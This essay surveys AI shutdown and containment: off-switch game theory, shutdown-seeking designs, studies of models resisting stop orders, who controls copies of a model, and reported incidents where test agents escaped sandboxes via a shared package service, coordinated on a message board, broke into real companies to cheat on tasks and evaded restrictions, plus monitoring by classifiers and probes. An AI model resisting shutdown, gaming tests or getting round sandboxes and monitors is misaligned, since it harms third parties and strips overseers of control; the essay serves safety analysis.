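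A robot should sometimes ignore its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the human first signals what she wants. With an imperfect human, the robot leaves its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

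Designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be safe but not very useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence justified made it more willing to defer but less valuable to the human. This loss of value was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledged that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot that could learn about her wishes elsewhere might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. I think a bigger limitation is the assumption that the robot wants what is best for the human and only lacks the details. A robot with some other goal, which is the kind people would most want to switch off, has no reason to defer in this game.

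### An AI that wants to shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson proposed building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its owners would make shutdown hard to reach and offer it as a reward for work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and promise the AI access once it has finished its tasks. If the AI learned to hack before then, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so its own goal would work as a tripwire.

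This goal is also much easier to define than human flourishing, and developers could train for it by rewarding an AI whenever it presses a shutdown button. It gives the AI less reason to go to extremes, because an AI that has shut down can't do anything more. An AI that wants to make 1,000 paperclips can never be quite sure that it has succeeded, so it might go on counting them and making spares indefinitely.

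The main objection to a shutdown-seeking AI, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that it would try to manipulate people into shutting it down, and the quickest way may be to behave alarmingly. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI's owners could make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down, for example by slowing the AI until it can barely think instead of turning it off at once. The owners would also learn from each failure, and the failed AI would at least be off. This reply is reasonable if the AI makes disturbing pictures to get attention, but much less so if its first attempt to frighten people does serious damage.

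*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) developed the idea with two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with worrying abilities can get out of it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. The shutdown button is between them. If the worry is unrestricted internet access, for instance, a visit to a particular public website could trigger the shutdown. The AI can have an ordinary job as its second goal, which it pursues if it can't reach the button.

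Conitzer listed the conditions under which this would guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level above which an AI can already leave the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one. That AI must go straight to the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. The last condition looks especially doubtful. A company whose expensive new AI keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and Conitzer worries about such an arms race.

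If an AI has copies, it is unclear what counts as shutting down. A reviewer of Goldstein and Robinson's paper suggested that an AI might believe it is identical with all its copies and try to destroy the world to make sure none of them is still running. An AI might also build helpers that don't have the goal of shutting down, although Goldstein and Robinson expect it to avoid this for the same reasons people would.

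### Do current models stop when told to?

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on working. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered in roughly nine runs out of ten when they had no instruction to allow the shutdown. Some models still interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs after being explicitly told not to. Oddly, models were less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

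It is unclear whether these models were trying to preserve themselves or just to finish their work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, looked at an earlier round of the experiment and concluded that the models had received ambiguous instructions and conflicting goals. When the researchers clarified the instructions, the models they tested stopped resisting. The researchers did not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they thought resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

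Thorstad gives further reasons not to read too much into the experiment. It was one study of one task, in which carrying on did no harm. A clear instruction in the user's message reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4, which accounted for much of the remaining resistance. The strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent.

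*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much larger set of tests. It inserted requests to stop into records of agents working on software tasks, then tested how seven recent models responded. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request really came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one collection of tasks, 1.4 per cent on another and 3.6 per cent on the third. The highest failure rate for any model on a single collection was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

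Results were generally worse in separate runs without the signature check. On the hardest collection, Qwen failed to comply in 47.5 per cent of tests and Fable 5 in 23 per cent. Obeying every stop request would also be unsafe, because anyone could stop an agent by hiding a fake order in a file. When Biyani and colleagues tested this, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake orders, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. An off-switch for an agent that reads strangers' files therefore needs a way to show who is giving the order. Orseau and Armstrong had already mentioned a digitally signed message as an alternative to the red button in 2016.

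These tests weaken Thorstad's complaint about relying on a single task, but they also give some support to the more innocent explanation, a fault in how models rank their instructions. Models that kept going often wrote that the task came first, that they had nearly finished or that the request looked suspicious. One treated a budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to hurry. Some continued even after the signature check confirmed the order. An operator who needs an agent to stop has a problem whatever the reason, though a ranking fault is probably easier to fix than a desire to survive.

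The tests do not show whether a model would prevent people from asking it to stop. A model that talked its operator out of asking would get a perfect score. The tests also measure only whether a model cooperates, but whoever controls the computer can end the program without asking the model. Companies and governments would presumably want a serious shutdown to work that way.

### One agent, one human and a switch that works

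The formal models have one agent, one human and a switch that works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that the robot could stand for all AI systems and the human for humanity, but they left the effect of adding a second human to future work.

Giving more people the switch can make it more or less useful. Suppose two people in the earlier example each independently make a mistake one time in five, and either can switch the robot off. Deferring is now worth 3.52 instead of 3.2, because they seldom both miss a bad action. With ten such people it is worth only 0.64, because at least one usually stops a good action by mistake. If all ten had to agree before the robot stopped, good actions would almost always go ahead, but so would most bad ones.

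Adding agents causes different problems. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility does not carry over naturally to several learners. If an operator stops one self-driving car, the cars behind it learn from having a stationary car in their way, even if the stopped car learns nothing from the interruption. Agents may also interfere with one another's switches. *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes research at two Californian universities in which models deceived people to keep other AI systems running, without being told to. A failure rate that is tolerable for one agent may also be intolerable for many. If a million instances received an order to stop and 0.3 per cent ignored it,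 3,000 would still be running.

The off-switch game also assumes that pressing the switch prevents the action. If the human always judges correctly but the switch works only half the time, the value of deferring falls from 6 to 2. If another copy of the robot, on a computer she can't reach, goes ahead whatever she decides, the value falls to −2, the same as if she had no switch.

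## Where does an AI model run today, and who controls each copy?

Operators of current models often have to deal with copies on computers they can't reach. Even a single task usually involves several machines with different owners. Suppose a small furniture company wants an agent to find unpaid invoices and email reminders to the customers.

### One task on several machines

The task starts in a program on the company's server. The program sends a request to the model developer's API, with instructions and a list of tools, such as one that searches the accounts and one that sends an email. The company can stop the task by ending this program. The developer runs the API, so it can also stop the task by refusing the request or cancelling the company's access key.

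An instance then answers from a group of chips in a data centre, which the developer may own or rent. Whoever operates the building could disconnect those chips. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own", so the instance does not open the accounts itself. It writes a request, for example to search for invoices more than thirty days late, and the company's program carries it out or refuses. The program sends back the result with the conversation so far, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer.

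Each request includes the earlier conversation, so different chips can handle each step. While the company's program searches the accounts, there may be no instance working on the task, only a text record and the program that will send it in the next request. Refusing that request would stop the agent regardless of which chips answered last, but switching off those chips would probably achieve nothing.

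Most tools run on the customer's side, including Anthropic's standard ones for running commands, controlling a browser and storing notes. If the agent keeps notes on late payers, the notes are stored on the furniture company's server, where the company can read or delete them. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so it can stop them directly.

To send the reminders, the agent also has to log in to an email service run by yet another company, which can suspend the account whatever the model's developer does. In *AI Kill Switches*, Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) call those who have technical control over a shutdown at a given level "intervention owners", and point out that the developer may not be one of them. The email service can stop the reminders but not the agent's search through the accounts. Stopping the model may not stop everything either. If the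 agent has already set up a small program on the company's server to send reminders every Monday, that program will keep running.

Developers increasingly offer to run the entire agent system. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that splits an agent into separate parts: the program that calls the model, a sandbox, a log of events and a vault for login credentials. If the calling program crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new one.

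This is good engineering for a customer who wants the invoices chased, but breaking one machine no longer stops the task, so someone has to tell the service to stop. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can interrupt an agent while it runs, and the service keeps each session's history until they delete it. They can also pause a schedule that starts new sessions, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The service also keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the service attaches the real key when a request leaves for a website the customer has approved. If the customer replaces a key in the vault, running sessions use the new one from their next request.

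The engineers who built the service call the model and the program that calls it the "brain", and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". They say they make "no assumptions about the number or location of brains or hands". The early advocates of boxing assumed a single AI in a known room, with no tools if possible.

Consumer agents now work in a similar way. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each agent has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can work on its owner's laptop. OpenAI's monitoring system can pause or stop the agent, but other companies run many of the services it uses.

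### Few places can train a model, but many can run one

All of this depends on the weights, which are just a large file. A trillion weights, also called parameters, take up about a terabyte at one byte each, which would fit on a good laptop's drive. The open-weight model *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the chipmaker AMD gives the size of its files as about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per parameter. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours. Turchin hoped that an AI of several petabytes would be too large to copy out easily. Kimi K3 is about nine times the size he gave for GPT-3, but still more than a thousand times smaller than an AI of several petabytes.

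Making the file is much harder than running it. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token. Training needs about 6, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every weight, and it has to repeat this for trillions of tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training: 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations
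- Writing a 1,000-token answer: 2 × 10¹² × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations

Training therefore takes as much computation as 60 billion such answers. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, training would take about 100 days on 14,000 chips, or about 475 years on eight. These are round numbers, and many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed for both training and answering.

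Eight chips are enough to run a very large model. AMD tested a single instance of Kimi K3 on eight of its MI355X chips, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights, rather than the speed needed to train it. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for serving customers, according to Northflank, a cloud company that sells help with such installations. Even that is a tiny fraction of what training requires.

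Running one copy of a model takes fewer chips than training it. A service with a billion users, however, needs a huge number of chips and may use more computation over its lifetime than training did. Someone with eight chips can run the entire model, but not on millions of tasks at once. This limits the harm a small site can do, though one copy could be enough for a patient attacker.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that the sites able to run a system are "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those that could have produced it. Regulation has mostly focused on producers. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that thresholds such as those in the EU's AI Act depend on the computation used in training, which made sense when a few laboratories ran a few very long computations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that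 most proposals for monitoring AI through its hardware also target training. Such measures may help a government identify who is making a powerful model, but they are much less useful for finding out where people run it afterwards.

### Five ways to hold a copy

Who controls a copy of a model depends on how its holder got it. The developer may host the model itself or let a cloud company host it. The developer may also license the weights to a customer for private use or publish them for anyone to download. Someone may also steal them. Several of these arrangements can exist at once for the same model, so control has to be assessed separately for each copy.

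The location of a copy does not reliably show who runs it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through two services. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates one of them, although customers log in and pay through AWS, while AWS handles the data for the other, Amazon Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's cloud whichever hosting option the customer chooses.

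For Bedrock, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns, with a separate account for each developer in each region. Developers have no access to these accounts, so they can't see the logs or what customers ask. For certain models, however, customers must agree to let AWS share their data with the developer. The developer can then see some of how people use the model, but still doesn't control the machines it runs on.

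Private licences can further reduce the developer's control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses the weights of a leading model, trains it further for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware. The developer therefore cannot shut the agent down when it starts breaking into other organisations.

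| Mode | Who can see its use | Who can stop it | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer, within its privacy rules | The developer for everyone, and each customer for its own tasks | Yes, by no longer serving it |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | The partner, and the developer if customers share data | The partner, possibly at the developer's request | Yes, if the partner cooperates |
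| Licensed for private use | The licensee | The licensee or the operator of its data centre | Only if the licence allows it and the licensee complies |
| Open-weight | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever runs that copy or controls its hardware | No |
| Stolen | The thief | The thief, or anyone who finds the hardware and has power over it | No, though police may seize the copies they find |

The answers about recall for the first two modes apply only if no copy has leaked. The table leaves out governments, which may be able to order any of these people to act, and electricity suppliers.

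### Is a widely spread model out of control?

A hosted model breaks most of the assumptions behind the early boxes. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Claude on three large clouds. Amazon offers it in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, Google offers it in all of these except Canada, and Microsoft offers it in the United States, with Europe to follow. Customers can keep their requests within a chosen region or let the service send them wherever there is spare capacity. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, a request using the global option can go to any of the company's commercial regions. The same page lists 15 regions, from São Paulo to Mumbai, where customers can create their own profiles for using models.

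ChatGPT has far too many users for one guard to read every answer. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts the number at about 1.2 billion people a week. Radar Digital (2026), in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, notes that the count may include the same person more than once, since people have several accounts and devices, but even half that number would be far too many. CTV News reported that OpenAI also had more than two million business customers by July 2026, and each can connect a model to its own tools.

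A model that its developer hosts therefore runs as many copies in many places and has many channels, but the developer still controls every copy. The developer decides whether the API responds to requests, and one decision can affect every customer. This makes the API a control point, a place from which one action stops or restricts many instances at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* warns that "There's no single plug to pull", because powerful systems run across many computers. That is true of the hardware, but a company can stop its own service without cutting the power in every data centre. Stopping the service is technically easy for the developer, though it is expensive for almost everyone else, including the businesses that depend on the model.

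Cloud hosting adds only a few parties that control copies of a model. To withdraw a Claude model completely, Anthropic would have to stop serving it and get AWS to stop serving the copies in Bedrock. This could cause delay or disagreement, particularly if the cloud company fears losing customers. Still, the parties know who the others are and have contracts with them.

A privately licensed copy may look much more like the machine that the early advocates pictured. Colgan and colleagues imagine one that a single firm manages on identifiable hardware in one data centre. Stopping it might even cause little disruption, since only that firm's customers would lose the service. But the firm doesn't know that the copy needs stopping, because the agent is feeding it false logs, and the developer has no way to shut the copy down.

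Considered across all its copies, an open-weight model fails every assumption, although a particular copy may satisfy them all. A hospital could run a copy on a single server with a few trained staff and no internet connection, and contain it quite well, but its precautions would have no effect on a copy in another country. A stolen model could also exist as a single copy in one room with one keeper, but that keeper would be the thief, and the developer might not know that the copy exists.

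A model can run in many places and still be under one company's control. A hosted model might run as 100,000 instances in thirty data centres, and one company could still decide to stop them all. To stop just two copies in two strangers' basements, someone would have to find them, and shutting down each copy would take a separate decision. A developer can open more data centres without giving up any control, but if it publishes the weights, it can quickly lose control of the model and has no way to regain it.

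The difference also matters when an agent moves. Colgan and colleagues caution that some agents seem able to set themselves up quickly on other devices, so cutting the power to one site would be useless. An agent's program and log are tiny compared with its weights, and moving them does not move the model. If the program still sends its requests to a hosted model, the developer can refuse them wherever they come from, provided it can recognise them. If the weights have moved too, refusing requests has no effect on that copy.

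## Can an AI that uses tools and shared networks be kept in a sandbox?

The sandbox is the part of an agent system that looks most like the boxes of the early proposals, but the model runs outside it, on other chips and often in another building. The model sends commands to the sandbox over a connection that has to stay open while the agent works. Deleting the sandbox afterwards does not affect the model's weights.

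### The parts of a sandbox

Suppose a developer wants to test whether an agent can repair a faulty program. The agent needs its own computer, which may be a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and programs but shares the core of the operating system with other containers. A virtual machine has its own complete operating system and is usually harder to break out of. The agent also needs permission to change and run the faulty program, but it does not need to read the operator's passwords. Controls outside the sandbox limit which network addresses the agent can contact. Some operators allow none, and others allow a short list.

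The agent may also have to install packages, which are software written by other people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's research sandboxes requested packages from a service that OpenAI hosted, which fetched them from the internet. The accompanying technical report adds that some tasks could also read web pages through a separate service with central rules. Many sandboxes shared these services, which seemed safer and more reliable than giving each sandbox its own internet connection.

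| Part | An agent's sandbox | The early sealed box |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The model runs elsewhere and sends in commands | The whole AI is inside |
| The machine | One of many virtual computers, which the operator can delete after the task | One computer or cluster in a guarded room |
| Permissions | Broad enough to write and run programs | Narrow, and for an oracle only enough to answer questions |
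| Network | A list of permitted destinations | No connection |
| Supporting services | Shared with other sandboxes | None, or inside the same walls |
| Output | Commands and files that may take effect before anybody reads them | Answers that a guard reads first |

Under Lampson's rule, a supporting service must be either confined or trusted. OpenAI's package service was not confined, because it needed internet access to do its job. OpenAI therefore had to trust it, and the sandboxes were only as secure as the service itself.

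### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that customers' agents get. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and never meant to release it. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

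The models got out through the package service that the sandboxes shared. OpenAI traces the course of events back to May:

- 12 May: during a training run, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file.
- 26 May: agents reach the internet through the service.
- 4 to 7 July: heavy use by agents makes the service fail. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the agents' notes, and resumes its cybersecurity tests.
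- 8 July: agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident.
- 19 to 21 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and makes the connection public.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained some private data and keys to internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. The agents also entered a few accounts belonging to customers of other companies.

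Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The agents did all this to try to cheat on a test. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. But some had read that the published version of the test also checks how a model found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version did not include that check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

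Bostrom and Turchin worried most about an AI that turns against the people containing it. OpenAI's agents apparently did not need that motive. They had a task they could not do and a lot of time, and they tended to keep trying.

### Shared services and shared notes

In the early literature, the AI was kept in a box whose walls a keeper could inspect, but a sandbox's boundary includes every service the agent can reach, and every service that those services can reach. If a sandbox can contact five services, and each of them can contact five others, there are 30 systems to secure besides the sandbox. OpenAI concluded that denying the agents a direct connection to the outside was not enough when they could reach it through shared services, cloud systems or private links.

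The laboratory container that Babcock and colleagues designed would have worked better here, because nothing inside it had an internet connection. Even an agent that took over the package service could not have reached the internet. However, the container's operators would have had to bring in every new package by hand.

The early picture also left out the possibility of many instances helping each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Some agents looked for weaknesses, others searched for passwords, and others tried to coordinate the work.

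As an invented example, if each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. On average only 1.2 agents get out if they can't communicate, but if they share a message board, one discovery can let out all 1,200. A sandbox's security against one agent in a test is therefore little evidence that it can hold 1,200.

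The message board resembled Lampson's covert channels, except that no human had planted a program to spy. OpenAI believes its agents learned to communicate in training that allowed them to cooperate, and then did the same where cooperation was not allowed.

An operator can delete a virtual computer after each task so that the next agent starts afresh, but a note left in a shared service is still there for that agent to read. Even erasing the notes in July did not restore the earlier state, because the research model had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet were available, and rebuilding a sandbox does not undo changes to a model's weights. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had become more common over one of the training runs behind that model.

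Communication also affected which agents behaved badly. Some read the board and declined to join in, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's role-play was a human, whereas the safeguard here was the agent's own scruples, which a short message from another agent overcame. Separate sandboxes are useful partly because they stop a reckless instance from recruiting more careful ones.

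### Models told they were offline

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

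In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped. These were six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but even a rate this low can lead to repeated incidents because developers make so many runs.

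Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that, according to Anthropic, the models had not "escaped", since the connection was open. In July, Anthropic also thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had regularly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this.

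Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of that explanation in September. By then the company had searched roughly 481 million records and confirmed one more incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access in January 2026. Its researchers also restarted the models from points partway through the July cases and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's original decision to stop seemed partly due to luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

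Anthropic named two faults in the models. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

The false statement in the instructions, "You do not have internet access", made the problem worse because a model that finds a connection anyway can conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write an order instead, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has configured the sandbox wrongly.

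Two further cases did not involve a faulty sandbox. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

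On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, some of it on US federal, state and local agency websites. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The October cases came from ordinary internal use as well as tests, and the restrictions that failed were often small, such as a fee or a limit on a tool. Limiting an AI to a list of permitted destinations does little to prevent harm at those destinations.

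### Stricter isolation and its price

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the incident took place, and locked away the weights of the research model. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster that are meant to be unchangeable from inside. High-risk work can't reach the internet directly or through another service, though it can use stored web content that a particular task needs. OpenAI aims to ensure that breaking one sandbox or one supporting service is not enough to escape.

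Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) conceded that the company's tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use sandboxes that can contact only the model's own API, and to check that restriction before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. This is close to Conitzer's nested sandboxes, though Anthropic wants both sandboxes to hold. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies have added monitors that can halt a run.

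A second barrier can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the earlier example, 1,200 agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, had a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one. Adding an independent barrier with the same odds would reduce that chance to about 0.1 per cent, but if both barriers accept the same stolen key, it stays near 70 per cent. The 956 secrets that agents could read inside OpenAI illustrate this risk, because they included credentials for a tool meant to detect intruders.

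The repairs delayed work at both companies. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, and Axios reported that the company had also delayed its next model, Astra. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that began in April, so the July incidents can't account for all of the disruption. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that neither company stopped developing models.

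Isolation also makes sandboxes less useful, which can sometimes undermine the isolation itself. The agent that left the first note in May needed a file that it couldn't reach. The restriction had made an ordinary task impossible, and agents most often started looking for a way around the rules when a task was impossible. An operator who closes off the internet without checking that the tasks can still be done may therefore give agents more reason to look for a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic now tells testers to confirm beforehand that every challenge has a solution.

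Sealed tests may also reveal less about how a model behaves outside. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case and tried newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. These results don't show what the newer models would do to a real company, and connecting them to the internet to find out would repeat the conditions that caused the original incident.

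The tradeoff is even harder for customers. The furniture company could let its agent reach only the accounts and the email service. That would block nearly all of the internet, but the agent could still email anyone.

### Did boxing fail, or were the boxes badly built?

The cause of Anthropic's four incidents "was not a model deciding to break out," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and this is right. The company believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and it is hard to see how they could have. Because the environments were online, the incidents can't show whether an offline sandbox works. They are evidence of how difficult it can be to know that a sandbox is offline. The earliest incident dates from January, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the connection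 until July, although both test AI for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI's case is less clear. There is plenty of evidence that its sandboxes were poorly built. Many shared a service with internet access, and the company had switched off protections it gives its customers. It later found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In late May, an internal team had seen agents on the message board and on the internet. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but decided there was no need to stop them.

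However, OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and the agents used previously unknown weaknesses. The company repaired the service in early July, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after it came back online. People found the flaws that Babcock and colleagues noted in sandboxing products long before models could search for them. Hardly anyone has ever built a good sandbox, if that means one whose supporting software has no undiscovered weaknesses.

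The incident is therefore good evidence against using a sandbox that relies on a shared service with its own internet connection to hold capable models over thousands of runs. It is much weaker evidence against a sandbox with no such service. Anthropic reviewed recent tests that ran inside its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside systems, although models had made use of several configuration mistakes. That is encouraging, but the company was checking its own work, and its models may not have tried as hard as OpenAI's did.

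A developer can probably use a nearly sealed sandbox for dangerous tests of unreleased models, since it chooses the tasks and can take a week to check the sandbox for ways out. A customer who wants an agent to read websites and write to strangers needs a more open one. That sandbox can protect the customer's other files and limit the damage from a mistake, but much of the harm the agent could do would go out through connections that the customer has approved.

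## Can tripwires work across millions of separate sessions?

The furniture company's agent can email anyone, so a list of permitted destinations will not stop it from sending something harmful, and somebody has to watch what it sends. Bostrom's tripwires were meant for this kind of monitoring, but of a single system. A developer that hosts a popular model has millions of sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and its staff could read only a tiny fraction. Most of today's tripwires are therefore other AI models, which alert a person when something looks wrong.

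### Where the alarms are

When one of the company's requests reaches the developer, a classifier can check it before the model starts work. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here allowed and prohibited. Another classifier can check the model's answer before the company receives it. Anthropic runs classifiers on both the inputs and outputs of its released models to block work such as developing malware.

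A probe is a very small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes internally. It can check those numbers while the model is working. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on a task, and probes that detect it in real time. Probes add little computation because the model has to produce those numbers anyway.

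Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Another model can check this reasoning for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around a safeguard. This monitoring is a crude form of the semantic tripwire that Babcock and colleagues wanted.

The last chance to intervene comes just before the agent acts, when another program can still refuse the tool call the model has requested. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review any tool call that needs special permission, then either block it or ask the user. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a stricter check for its own tests. It checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to leave it or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

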